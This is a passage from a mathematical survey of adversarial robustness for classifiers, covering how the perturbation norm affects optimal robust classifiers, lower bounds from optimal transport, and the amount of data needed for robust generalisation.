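| Square standing on a corner | 2.83 | 4.00 | 5.66 |

Among regions A of a given volume, an adversary with perturbation ball B does the least damage to one with the same shape as B. This holds in every dimension by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of A + εB from below, with equality when A is a scaled copy of B.

A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence a network's prediction, and the maps of adversarially trained networks tend to be sparse. This may be because ℓ∞ training penalises a gradient less if it lies along few axes, as Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Their theory covers two-layer ReLU networks.

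Chambolle, Lisini and Lussardi (2012), in *A Remark on the Anisotropic Outer Minkowski content*, proved the geometric part of the expansion, with volume in place of data. For a bounded convex set B with the origin in its interior, the volume a set gains per unit of ε tends to the integral of B's support function over the set's boundary. The result requires only that the limit for the Euclidean ball exists and equals the ordinary perimeter. Rough sets can violate this condition. *Existence of Anisotropic Minkowski Content* (2025) mentions a set in three dimensions for which the Euclidean limit does not exist, although the limit does exist when B is any flat disc.

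Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, included the data densities in the analysis for Euclidean balls. They proved that the nonlocal perimeter Gamma-converges, a type of convergence designed so that minimisers converge to a minimiser of the limit. Classifiers can tie for the lowest standard error. For example, if ρ₊ and ρ₋ are equal throughout some region, a boundary can cross that region anywhere without changing the standard error. Under some regularity conditions, as ε tends to 0, the best robust classifiers approach one with the smallest density-weighted boundary among those with the lowest standard error.

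Bungert and Stinson's limit also allows densities that jump, where the sum ρ₊ + ρ₋ is no longer the right weight. Suppose inputs labelled +1 are uniform on (−1, 0), inputs labelled −1 are uniform on (0, 1), and the classes are equally common. A threshold at 0 has no standard error and a robust error of ε, so its perimeter term is 1. Moving the threshold to a point t slightly beyond ε halves the perimeter term, because only one class now lies near the threshold, and the limit assigns this lower value to the boundary at 0. The move does not lower the robust error, because it adds a standard error of t/2. Every threshold within ε of 0 has the same robust error, and thresholds further away have a higher one.

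### Existence of a best classifier

The expansion applies to a given classifier and does not establish whether any classifier attains the lowest robust error or whether classifiers can only approach it. Defining the robust error also takes care, because enlarging a Borel set (a member of the standard family of sets that have probabilities) by closed balls can produce a set that is not Borel. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) avoids this problem by using the larger family of universally measurable sets, which remain universally measurable when enlarged by closed balls.

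Morris and Murray use open balls instead, as do Bungert and Stinson. Enlarging any set by open balls gives a union of open sets, which is open and so always has a probability. But an open ball of radius 0 is empty, so robust error at ε = 0 no longer equals standard error.

One can also simplify a classifier without increasing its robust error by shrinking A to the union of all copies of εB that it contains. Safe examples labelled +1 remain safe because the whole neighbourhood of each is one of these copies. Safe examples labelled −1 also remain safe, and some unsafe ones may become safe, because the new region lies inside the old one. So if a best classifier exists, one can choose its region A to be a union of copies of εB, which for ℓ∞ are cubes of side 2ε.

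The best classifier is not always unique, as the uniform example shows. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes a more extreme case on the real line, where the lowest robust error is 1/2. Always predicting +1 achieves this error, as does predicting +1 only for non-negative inputs.

For open balls, the existence proof replaces the region A by a function u with values between 0 and 1, where u(x) is the strength of the prediction +1 at x. The perimeter then becomes the adversarial total variation,

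$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big(\sup_{x+\varepsilon B}u-u(x)\Big)\rho_-(x)\,dx+\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big(u(x)-\inf_{x+\varepsilon B}u\Big)\rho_+(x)\,dx.$$

The rigorous version ignores values of u on sets of measure zero. The standard error plus ε times this quantity is convex in u, and its minimisers yield optimal binary classifiers.

In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) express the same quantity as a maximum over randomised attacks. The largest value of a continuous function u on a closed ball equals the largest average of u over all probability distributions on that ball. An attack plan assigns such a distribution to every input. For a fixed plan, the average change in u is linear in u, so the total variation is a maximum of linear functions. Each plan that reaches the maximum gives a subgradient, which measures how much probability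 the plan moves into and out of each place. The result holds in many metric spaces, including ℝ^d with any norm.

A maximising plan always exists if u is continuous and vanishes at infinity. For general bounded functions, Bungert and Schmitt use plans with densities, which usually approach the supremum without reaching it. The duality may eventually help with optimisation, since provably convergent algorithms for removing noise from images use related formulas. Adversarial training currently differentiates the loss at the worst perturbation found, which Danskin's theorem justifies only if the worst perturbation is unique. Bungert and Schmitt call their work a first step and leave the training algorithm to later research.

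### How far the best boundary moves

Let A₀ be the region where ρ₊ exceeds ρ₋, which has the lowest standard error, and let A_ε be a region with the lowest robust error. Morris and colleagues bound the Hausdorff distance between these regions within any bounded part of the space. This distance is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other. It is at most a constant times √ε for every norm if the boundary of A₀ is Lipschitz, meaning that it may have corners but no cusps. If the boundary is also regular with respect to the norm, the distance is at most a constant times ε.

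The theorem assumes that the densities are continuous, that their sum is positive everywhere, and that near the boundary the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. Its bound is much better than an earlier rate of ε^(1/(d+2)), which is about 0.999 for CIFAR-10's dimension d and ε = 8/255. The new exponents do not depend on d, but the constants do. In the regular case the constant grows linearly with d if the other properties of the densities stay fixed, so the bound is still weak for images.

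The proof removes a ball from a classifier and compares the errors this prevents with the errors it may add. Suppose A_ε extends a distance D beyond A₀, and the ball removed has radius r + ε and is centred on the furthest point. The adversary can no longer push examples labelled −1 within distance r of the centre into the region, but examples labelled +1 within distance r + 2ε of the centre may become errors. The larger ball has about 1 + 2dε/r times the volume of the smaller one, while ρ₋ exceeds ρ₊ there by an amount proportional to D. Removing the ball therefore lowers the robust error if D is large compared with dε/r. If A_ε is already optimal, its robust error cannot be lowered, so D cannot be that large.

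The ball must stay outside A₀, so in general r can be at most about D. Then D² is at most of order dε, which gives the √ε rate. If the boundary is regular, a ball of fixed radius can touch the protruding part from outside, so D is at most of order dε.

The rate √ε is probably the best possible in general, because the boundary can have corners. For a right-angled corner and an ℓ2 adversary, replacing the tip with an arc of radius r shortens the boundary by (2 − π/2)r, which reduces the robust error by an amount proportional to εr. The change also misclassifies an area of order r², in which the densities differ by order r, so it adds error of order r³. The two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε.

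Regularity depends on the norm because it concerns the adversary's best direction of attack. At a boundary point with normal ν, that direction is a vector v that has size 1 in the norm of B and satisfies $v\cdot\nu=\|\nu\|_{B*}$. The boundary is regular if we can choose v at each point so that it changes at a bounded rate along the boundary. For ℓ2 the only choice is v = ν, so regularity is ordinary smoothness. A flat boundary is regular for every norm, since v can be constant.

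For ℓ∞, v has entries sign(νᵢ), except that an entry can take any value from −1 to 1 where νᵢ = 0. A square with sides parallel to the axes is regular despite its corners. On the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, we can choose v = (1, x₂) on the right side and v = (x₁, 1) on the top, and both equal (1, 1) at the corner where the sides meet. A disc is not regular, because v must be (1, 1) just above its rightmost point and (1, −1) just below it.

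For ℓ1, v must put all its weight on the coordinates where |νᵢ| is largest. A square standing on a corner is regular for ℓ1 because the two entries of the normal ν have equal absolute value on each side, so v can shift gradually from one coordinate to the other. A square with sides parallel to the axes is not regular, because v has to jump from one axis to the other at each corner.

A smooth boundary can therefore move further than order ε under ℓ∞, and a balance like the one for the corner suggests how far. Under ℓ∞, slicing a cap of height h off the right of a disc reduces the error due to perturbations by order εh. The cap has area of order h^(3/2), and the densities in it differ by order h, so the cut raises the error without perturbations by order h^(5/2). The two effects balance when h is of order ε^(2/3), which lies between the two rates in the theorem. Under ℓ2, the same cut reduces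 the error due to perturbations by only order εh^(3/2), so the effects balance when h is of order ε.

When the boundary moves by order ε, the standard error rises only by order ε², because the two densities are equal on the original boundary. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found the same order for Gaussian classes.

Morris and colleagues also prove both rates for classifiers fitted to n random examples, provided the data fill a bounded region and n is large enough. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, n must exceed ε^(−3d/2) for the √ε rate and roughly ε^(−2d) for the ε rate. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, these thresholds are 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰.

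The original proof of this finite-data theorem worked only for smooth norms, which exclude ℓ1 and ℓ∞. ChatGPT 5.6 first supplied the proof of a lemma that removes this restriction. The lemma bounds the volume of the layer near the surface of a union of balls of radius ε around finitely many points. If η is at most ε/(8d), the layer within η of the surface has volume at most a constant times dη/ε times the volume of the union. The proof assigns every location to its nearest point and shrinks each resulting cell towards that point. It works for any norm because each cell contains the whole segment from any of its locations to that point.

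Although A₀ and A_ε are close, a learner may be unable to approach both as fast as possible. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies a range of budgets for which no classifier can attain the best worst-case learning rate for both standard and robust error.

### Pairing examples from opposite classes

At larger budgets, the adversary can force errors whatever the shape of the decision boundary. If the neighbourhoods of an example x labelled +1 and an example x' labelled −1 overlap, the adversary can turn both into the same input, and every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. For neighbourhoods x + εB and x' + εB, this happens when $\|x-x'\|_B\le2\varepsilon$, because the adversary can then move both examples to their midpoint.

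Bhagoji and colleagues turned this observation into an exact formula. Let X and X′ be random examples of the two classes, which are equally common. A coupling is a way of drawing X and X′ together that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. The lowest robust error is

$$\min_f R_N(f)=\tfrac12\,\max_{\text{couplings}}\Pr\big[N(X)\cap N(X')\neq\varnothing\big].$$

Finding the best coupling is an optimal transport problem whose cost function is 0 for two examples with overlapping neighbourhoods and 1 otherwise. The theorem holds for any data distribution, under the same conditions on N(x) that guarantee a best classifier exists.

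With k examples in each class, the coupling becomes a matching in the graph whose edges join examples of opposite classes with overlapping neighbourhoods. A matching is a set of edges with no example in common. If the largest matching has m edges, the lowest robust error rate is m/(2k). No classifier does better, because every classifier errs on at least one example from each matched pair. The rate can be reached because, by the König–Egerváry theorem, some set of m examples touches every edge. Without those examples, the remaining neighbourhoods of opposite classes do not overlap, so a classifier can label all of them correctly.

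For example, suppose the inputs labelled +1 are 1 and 5, the inputs labelled −1 are 0 and 2, and ε = 0.6. The input 1 conflicts with both 0 and 2, so three of the four examples have a conflict. Allowing an error on the input 1 resolves both conflicts, so the lowest error rate is 1/4.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, connects the transport cost to enlarged sets through a theorem of Strassen. For a norm, with P₊ and P₋ the distributions of the two classes, the lowest robust error becomes

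$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\sup_U\big[P_+(U)-P_-(U^{2\varepsilon})\big]\Big),$$

where U ranges over closed sets. Here U is a set in which examples labelled +1 are safe. The classifier must predict +1 throughout U^ε, and the adversary can then push any example labelled −1 in U^(2ε) into that region. Dohmatob notes that the distance version of the theorem needs midpoints. If inputs must be whole numbers, for instance, an adversary with ε = 1/2 cannot move 0 or 1 at all, although their distance is 2ε.

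### Lower bounds for image data

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the matching formula to classes 3 and 7 of three image collections: the handwritten digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images per class and computed all four million Euclidean distances between images of different classes. For each ℓ2 budget ε, they marked the pairs at most 2ε apart and used a standard assignment algorithm to find the largest matching.

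They compared the resulting minimum with the error of networks adversarially trained on the same task. They used a small three-layer convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. These networks had accuracies of 99.9% and 97% on unaltered images. Under projected gradient descent attacks, their errors were above the minimum, and the gap widened as the perturbation budget ε grew, most clearly on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training failed to converge beyond ε = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks might find more errors, so the true gap could be larger.

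The gap is real for the sampled images, because the theorem guarantees that some classifier attains the minimum on them. But that classifier could memorise neighbourhoods around the 4,000 images and might do badly on new ones. With more images, more pairs would probably fall within 2ε of each other, and the minimum would rise.

The minimum error reached chance at a much larger ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. Part of the difference may come from dimension alone, since changing every coordinate by the same amount gives a perturbation with about twice the ℓ2 norm in CIFAR-10's 3072 coordinates as in MNIST's 784.

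For the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum error was zero at almost every budget tested. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is their largest difference at any one coordinate, so a single pixel that is black in one digit and white in the other puts the images at distance 1. Such a pair conflicts only when ε reaches 0.5. At that budget the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the minimum error jumps to 1/2.

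## How the norm changes the amount of data needed

A classifier with low robust error may exist and still be hard to learn from a limited sample. Yin and colleagues note that adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 can reach about 96% robust accuracy on the training images but only 47% on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that at least part of this difficulty arises because robust learning needs more data. They prove that, in a simple data model, robustness can require far more examples than standard accuracy, whatever the training algorithm or model family. Their experiments on image datasets show a similar gap.

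### Gaussian classes with a random mean

The model is again two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, but the learner must now estimate μ from n labelled examples. Let Σ = I, and let the entries of μ be independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/m, so a typical entry has size 1/√m. A simple learner averages the vectors yᵢxᵢ and uses the result as its weights w. These weights equal μ plus noise with standard deviation 1/√n in each coordinate.

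The noise mostly cancels in w·μ because its entries have random signs. It does not cancel in ‖w‖₁, which adds up magnitudes, and an ℓ∞ adversary lowers the score by exactly ε‖w‖₁. For large d, the average robust margin is approximately

$$w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\;\approx\;\frac dm-\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;d\,\sqrt{\tfrac1m+\tfrac1n}.$$

The budget as a fraction of a typical entry of μ is a = ε√m. The margin is positive only if n exceeds m/(π/(2a²) − 1), which is about 0.64a²m for small a. Schmidt and colleagues studied a low-noise case in which m grows like √d. One example is then enough for low standard error at any dimension, but the number needed for robustness grows like √d. Yin and colleagues also summarise the result as a constant number of examples for standard error and order √d for robustness.

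Schmidt and colleagues left a small gap between their bounds. In the notation used here, they showed that the required n lies between a²√d/log d and a²√d, up to constants. Bhagoji and colleagues closed this gap by finding the best possible learner. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1{m+n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i,$$

and the next example looks like a draw from two Gaussian classes with means μ̂ and −μ̂. The theorem for known means applies to these classes, so the learner should use the weights μ̂ − ẑ, where ẑ is the point of εB closest to μ̂. Averaging over training sets gives the lowest expected robust error of any learning rule:

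$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Phi(\|\hat\mu-\hat z\|_2)\big]=\Pr\big[V\in S(\rho,\varepsilon\rho)\big],\qquad \rho^2=\frac{m(m+n)}{n}.$$

Here V is a standard Gaussian vector in d + 1 dimensions, and S(α, β) is the set of pairs (x, t) with t ≥ 0 for which x lies in tαA + βB, where A is the Euclidean unit ball. The first d coordinates of V represent ρμ̂ and the last represents the noise in the new example. The formula omits the remaining uncertainty about μ, which raises the variance of the next example from 1 to 1 + 1/(m + n). This makes little difference when m + n is large. The set S(0, ερ) gives the earlier lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, which counts only the cases where μ̂ lies inside εB and the learner has to guess. The set S(ρ, 0) gives the error without an adversary. (The caption of the paper's figure swaps these two labels.)

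The square-root growth is clear only in very high dimension. For example, with d = 10⁸, m = 2500 and ε = 0.005, the budget is a quarter of a typical entry of μ. After one example, the averaging learner has a standard error of about 0.00003, but its robust error under ℓ∞ is much higher.

| Examples | Robust error of averaging | Lowest robust error of any learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
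| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| 120 | 0.002 | about 0 |

The best learner does better because, for ℓ∞, subtracting ẑ sets every entry of μ̂ smaller than ε to zero, and most of those entries are largely noise. For large d, the exact formula gives a requirement of order a²√d/log d, the lower end of the earlier range. Under an ℓ2 attack with the same ε of 0.005, averaging needs only one example, because the adversary lowers the standardised margin from 4 to 3.995. An ℓ2 adversary would need a budget proportional to the length of μ, here about 200, to make the number of examples needed for averaging grow at order √d.

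The extra examples do not all need labels. Dan and colleagues cite three 2019 papers showing that, with enough unlabelled data, high robust accuracy takes no more labelled examples than standard learning.

### The plug-in estimator

Dan and colleagues drop the assumption that μ is random and allow any unknown covariance Σ. Their estimator replaces the unknown quantities in the formula for the best classifier with estimates:

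1. Compute the average μ̂ of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, and their sample covariance Σ̂.
2. Find the point ẑ of εB that is closest to μ̂, measuring distance with Σ̂⁻¹ in place of Σ⁻¹.
3. Use the weights ŵ = Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ).

The second step is a convex quadratic problem, so the method is efficient. The method needs more examples than dimensions, because otherwise Σ̂ has no inverse.

Let s be the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the class means after the best attack in units of the noise. The excess error is the classifier's robust error minus the lowest possible one. For every closed, convex, symmetric B, with s bounded away from zero, the plug-in estimator has an excess error of order at most

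$$e^{-s^2/8}\cdot s\cdot\frac dn.$$

No estimator can guarantee an excess error of lower order than e^(−(1/8 + o(1))s²)·d/n over all problems with the same s, where o(1) vanishes as s grows. The two bounds therefore match up to lower-order terms in s, and B affects the rate only through s.

The upper bound does not require B to be smooth, even though ẑ can change abruptly with μ̂ when B has corners. The proof splits the loss of margin into four terms. Two are negative squares. The third is w\*·(ẑ − z\*), where w\* and z\* are the true best weights and shift. The closest-point condition makes this term zero or negative for any convex B. The fourth depends only on the errors in μ̂ and Σ̂, which are of order √(d/n) and enter as a square, giving the rate d/n.

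The lower bound comes from comparing robust learning with standard learning. For any classifier, the excess robust error with mean μ is at least the excess standard error with mean μ − z\*, because the adversary can turn the first problem into the second by shifting the classes. Every standard problem with ratio s arises in this way from some robust problem.

The norm can still have a large effect through s. For the earlier mean with a hundred entries of 0.2, with Σ = I and ε = 0.1, the ratio s is 4 without an adversary, 3.98 under ℓ1, 3.8 under ℓ2 and 2 under ℓ∞. The factor e^(−s²/8) is 0.135, 0.138, 0.164 and 0.607 respectively. By this factor alone, the ℓ2 problem needs about 1.2 times as many examples as the ordinary problem for the same excess error, and the ℓ∞ problem needs about 4.5 times as many.

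The lower bound is for the worst case, so individual problems with the same s can be easier. Suppose μ has length 2, the adversary is ℓ2 with ε = 1, and the learner knows that Σ = I. The adversary reduces the length of the mean to 1, so s = 2. The learner only needs the direction of μ, which is easier to estimate when μ is longer. The learner's excess error is therefore about half that of an ordinary problem with the same s, where the mean has length 1.

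Dan and colleagues tested the estimator in 50 dimensions under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 and Σ = I. The first entry of the mean was r + ε and the other 49 were ε, with r equal to 0.5, 1 or 2, so s was 1, 2 or 4. They used between 50 and 12,800 training examples and averaged ten runs for each setting. As n grew, the excess error of the plug-in estimator fell towards zero, while that of the averaging classifier levelled off above zero. With unlimited data, averaging finds the best *standard* classifier, whose excess error under the robust error formula is about 0.064, 0.041 and 0.006 for r = 0.5, 1 and 2. The design suits the plug-in estimator because the adversary can erase exactly 49 of the 50 features.

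### Linear classifiers on arbitrary data

For data that are not Gaussian, researchers bound the gap between training and test error with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Draw signs ξ₁, …, ξₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F on the sample is

$$\mathfrak{R}(F)=\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i f(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

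A class that can match random signs can also fit accidental patterns in the training data. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, never increases with the margin, and has slope at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has an expected worst-case loss no greater than the sum of its average worst-case loss on the n training examples, twice the complexity of the robust margins, and 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

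Consider linear classifiers with ‖w‖_r ≤ W under an ℓp attack. Their robust margins are y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_q, where q is the dual exponent of p. Write u for the average of ξᵢyᵢxᵢ and v for the average of ξᵢ. The complexity is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sup_{\|w\|_r\le W}\big(w\cdot u-\varepsilon v\|w\|_q\big)\Big].$$

The first term alone gives the ordinary complexity. The second can add to it only when v is negative, and the average of max(−v, 0) is at most 1/(2√n). The largest value of ‖w‖_q when ‖w‖_r ≤ 1 is 1 if r ≤ q, attained by a vector with one non-zero entry. If r > q, it is d^(1/q − 1/r), attained by a vector with equal entries. Since 1/q = 1 − 1/p, the adversary adds at most

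$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\big(d^{\,1-1/p-1/r},\,1\big).$$

Yin and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this order for ℓ∞ attacks, and Awasthi and colleagues extended them to every p. The lower bound states that the robust complexity is at least the ordinary complexity and also at least 1/√2 times the extra term, so the dimension factor is unavoidable. At CIFAR-10's dimension, d = 3072, the factor takes these values:

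| Attack | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | ‖w‖∞ ≤ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 55 | 3072 |

Because the extra term falls like 1/√n, shrinking it by a factor of 55 would take about 3,000 times as many examples. The derivation also works for any symmetric convex B, with the extra term at most ε/(2√n) times the largest dual norm $\|w\|_{B*}$ in the class. Bounding that dual norm by W therefore removes the explicit dependence on dimension.

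Matching the norms does not fully work for neural networks. Yin and colleagues consider ℓ∞ attacks on networks whose weight matrices have a bounded product of spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The robust complexity of this class is at least of order ε√(d/n). They contrast this with an ordinary bound that depends only logarithmically on dimension, but that bound also requires a limit on a second norm of each matrix, so the two results concern different classes. For networks with one hidden layer of N units, the upper bound of Awasthi and colleagues contains the factor from the table and another of order √(dN), and matching the norms removes only the factor from the table.

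*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the difference between robust and ordinary complexity, and the bound does not depend on the network's width or depth or on the diameter of the data. It applies to general measures of perturbation size, including every norm. In exchange, a quantity of order n^(−1/d) replaces the rate 1/√n. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images this quantity is about 0.996, so collecting more images would barely improve the bound.

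### Sparse and dense problems

With W held fixed as r changes, ℓ1-bounded weights appear preferable against ℓ∞ attacks in the table. But a class is only useful if it contains a good classifier w\*, so W must be at least ‖w\*‖_r, which depends on r. If w\* has d entries of equal size, its ℓ1 norm is √d times its ℓ2 norm. Switching from an ℓ2 to an ℓ1 bound then removes a factor of √d from the table but increases the required W by the same factor.

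Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, therefore compare the whole bound. They assume that some w\* classifies every input correctly under every allowed perturbation. If w\* is scaled so that its robust margins are at least 1, the bounds on robust error under ℓ∞ attacks are, apart from constants and a confidence term,

$$\frac{\|w^*\|_1\big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon\big)}{\sqrt n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\|w^*\|_2\big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

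The first applies to ℓ1-bounded weights and the second to ℓ2-bounded weights. The comparison depends on whether w\* and the inputs are dense, with about d entries of size around 1, or k-sparse, with k such entries and zeros elsewhere. The table below omits the common factor 1/√n.

| w\* | Inputs | ℓ1-bounded weights | ℓ2-bounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
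| k-sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

When both w\* and the inputs are dense, the bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor, which matters less as ε grows. When w\* is sparse and the inputs are dense, for example when only a few of many active features determine the label, the ℓ1 bound is better even without an adversary.

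When both the inputs and the weights are sparse, the adversary can change which bound is smaller. With d = 3072 and k = 10, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds are about 28 and 10 at ε = 0, but about 31 and 54 at ε = 0.25. The ℓ2 bound rises faster because an ℓ∞ adversary can perturb all 3072 coordinates, including those that are zero in every input.

When w\* is dense and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ2 bound is better even though the attack is ℓ∞. Assuming that w\* is robust strengthens this conclusion. The score w\*·x has size at most about k, and the adversary can shift it by ε‖w\*‖₁, which is about εd, so w\* can be robust only if ε is at most about k/d, or 0.003 in the example. At that ε, the ℓ1 bound is about 8,700 and the ℓ2 bound is about 185.

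These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they do not prove that one class generalises better. Tsilivis and colleagues checked them on synthetic data by comparing training methods that favour a small ℓ1 norm with one that favours a small ℓ2 norm. When w\* had 4 non-zero entries and the inputs had 512, the ℓ1 methods did better without an adversary, and their advantage grew under ℓ∞ attacks. When w\* was dense and the inputs very sparse, the ℓ1 method they tested had no advantage. When both were dense, the bounds were less accurate. The methods generalised about equally well without an adversary, but under attack with scarce training data, the ℓ2 method's gap between training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger.

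### Why the Gaussian and Rademacher results differ

The Gaussian rate contains d/n for every norm, while the Rademacher bound can differ between norms by a factor of 55 or more, because Dan and colleagues fix the difficulty parameter s, whereas Awasthi and colleagues fix the weight bound W and the budget ε. Changing the attack from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ at the same ε usually lowers s, which worsens the Gaussian rate but leaves d/n unchanged. The Rademacher bound has to cover every w in the class, including weights spread over all the features, which an ℓ∞ adversary damages most.

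The two results can agree when the budgets are comparable. For the mean with a hundred entries of 0.2, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 and an ℓ2 attack with ε = 1 both halve the mean and leave s = 2. With ℓ2-bounded weights, the extra Rademacher terms are also equal, because 0.1 × √100 = 1.

For the mean (2, 0, …, 0), the same ℓ∞ attack leaves s = 3.8 and the same ℓ2 attack leaves s = 2, so the ℓ∞ problem is much easier. The extra Rademacher terms are still equal, because the ℓ2 bound on w still allows weights spread over all hundred features. An ℓ1 bound with the same W excludes most of those weights and makes the extra term for the ℓ∞ attack ten times smaller. It still allows the best w, which has a single non-zero entry and therefore equal ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

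Other measures of complexity can fail to show the effect of the norm at all. The VC dimension of linear classifiers is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. Yin and colleagues cite a proof that it does not increase in the adversarial setting, and point out that this does not explain the observed difficulty of robust generalisation.

### When more data widens the gap between models

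More data lowers a robust model's excess robust error, but it may not bring the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs closer to a standard model's. Chen, Min and colleagues study this in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) for ℓ∞ attacks on two Gaussian classes with uncorrelated features. They keep every weight between −W and W and use the loss −y(w·x), so their gap is a difference in average margin, not error rate.

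With this loss, each feature can be treated separately. The standard learner gives a feature the weight W or −W according to the sign of its estimated mean. The robust learner does the same if the estimate is larger than ε in magnitude, and otherwise gives the feature no weight. If ε exceeds every entry of μ, more data makes the standard model better at choosing signs and eventually convinces the robust learner to ignore every feature. The gap grows with every additional example and approaches W‖μ‖₁. (The paper gives twice this limit, but a model with zero weights has an average margin of zero, and the best standard model has one of W‖μ‖₁.)

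If ε is smaller than every non-zero entry of μ, the gap first grows and later shrinks to zero. With a single feature of mean 1, noise of standard deviation 2 and ε = 0.9, the theorem guarantees that the gap grows at least until n = 18. The growing stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches the mean. If some entries of μ are above ε and others are below it, the robust learner eventually ignores only the weaker features, and this causes the gap that remains.

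The gap depends on the ℓ∞ attack being able to erase features one at a time. If the attack and the weight bound both use ℓ2, the standard and robust learners choose the same weights whenever the estimated mean has ℓ2 norm greater than ε. The gap then tends to zero for every μ with ‖μ‖₂ > ε, however small its individual entries are.

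## Matching the regulariser and the optimiser to the perturbation norm

Adversarial training already puts the dual norm of the weights inside the loss, but a further penalty on the weights can still affect robust error. When there are few examples for the number of dimensions, many weight vectors have almost no worst-case loss on the training set, and their robust errors on new inputs can differ widely. An explicit penalty or, if there is none, the optimisation algorithm then determines which of these vectors training finds. Either one favours weights that are small in a particular norm, which may or may not suit the attack.

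### The case for the dual norm

Suppose a trainer minimises the total worst-case loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖_r^r. Against an ℓp attack, the obvious choice for r is the dual exponent q. The ℓp distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖_q, so among all vectors that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the one with the smallest ℓq norm keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. The Rademacher bounds of the previous section also favour a small ℓq norm, because their adversarial term is proportional to the largest ℓq norm in the class.

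Neither argument is conclusive. A large distance from the training examples does not guarantee a low error on new ones, and the Rademacher bounds are only upper bounds. A penalty also affects how accurately the trained weights estimate the true ones, and the dual of the attack norm may be a poor choice for that purpose.

### Exact errors for Gaussian inputs

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculate both effects exactly in a simple model. Inputs come from N(0, I), and the label is the sign of w₀·x for some unknown true weights w₀, possibly with noise. The sample size n and the dimension d grow to infinity together, with n/d fixed. For ℓp attacks with p > 1, the standard and robust errors of the trained weights ŵ then depend on only three numbers:

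$$\frac{w_0\cdot\hat w}{d},\qquad \frac{\|\hat w\|_2^2}{d},\qquad \frac{\|\hat w\|_q^q}{d}.$$

Together with the length of w₀, the first two determine the angle θ between ŵ and w₀. Without label noise, the standard error is θ/π. The adversary can flip a correct prediction when the score, divided by ‖ŵ‖₂, has magnitude below t = ε‖ŵ‖_q/‖ŵ‖₂. That scaled score is a standard Gaussian variable, and a prediction whose scaled score has magnitude ν is correct with probability Φ(ν cot θ), where Φ = 1 − Φ̄. With γ for the standard Gaussian density, the robust error is therefore

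$$\frac{\theta}{\pi}+2\int_0^{t}\Phi(\nu\cot\theta)\,\gamma(\nu)\,d\nu.$$

The second term is the boundary error, the probability that a prediction is correct but the adversary can change it. A good penalty must keep both θ and the ratio ‖ŵ‖_q/‖ŵ‖₂ small.

These aims can conflict. Under an ℓ∞ attack the ratio is ‖ŵ‖₁/‖ŵ‖₂, which can be as large as √d, so Vilucchio and colleagues shrink the budget as ε = κ/√d with κ fixed. For example, a dense classifier might have a standard error of 0.20 and a ratio of 0.8√d, and a sparser one a standard error of 0.30 and a ratio of 0.25√d. At κ = 0.2, their robust errors are about 0.27 and 0.32, so the dense classifier is better. At κ = 0.5, they are about 0.39 and 0.35, so the sparser classifier is better even though it estimates w₀ less accurately.

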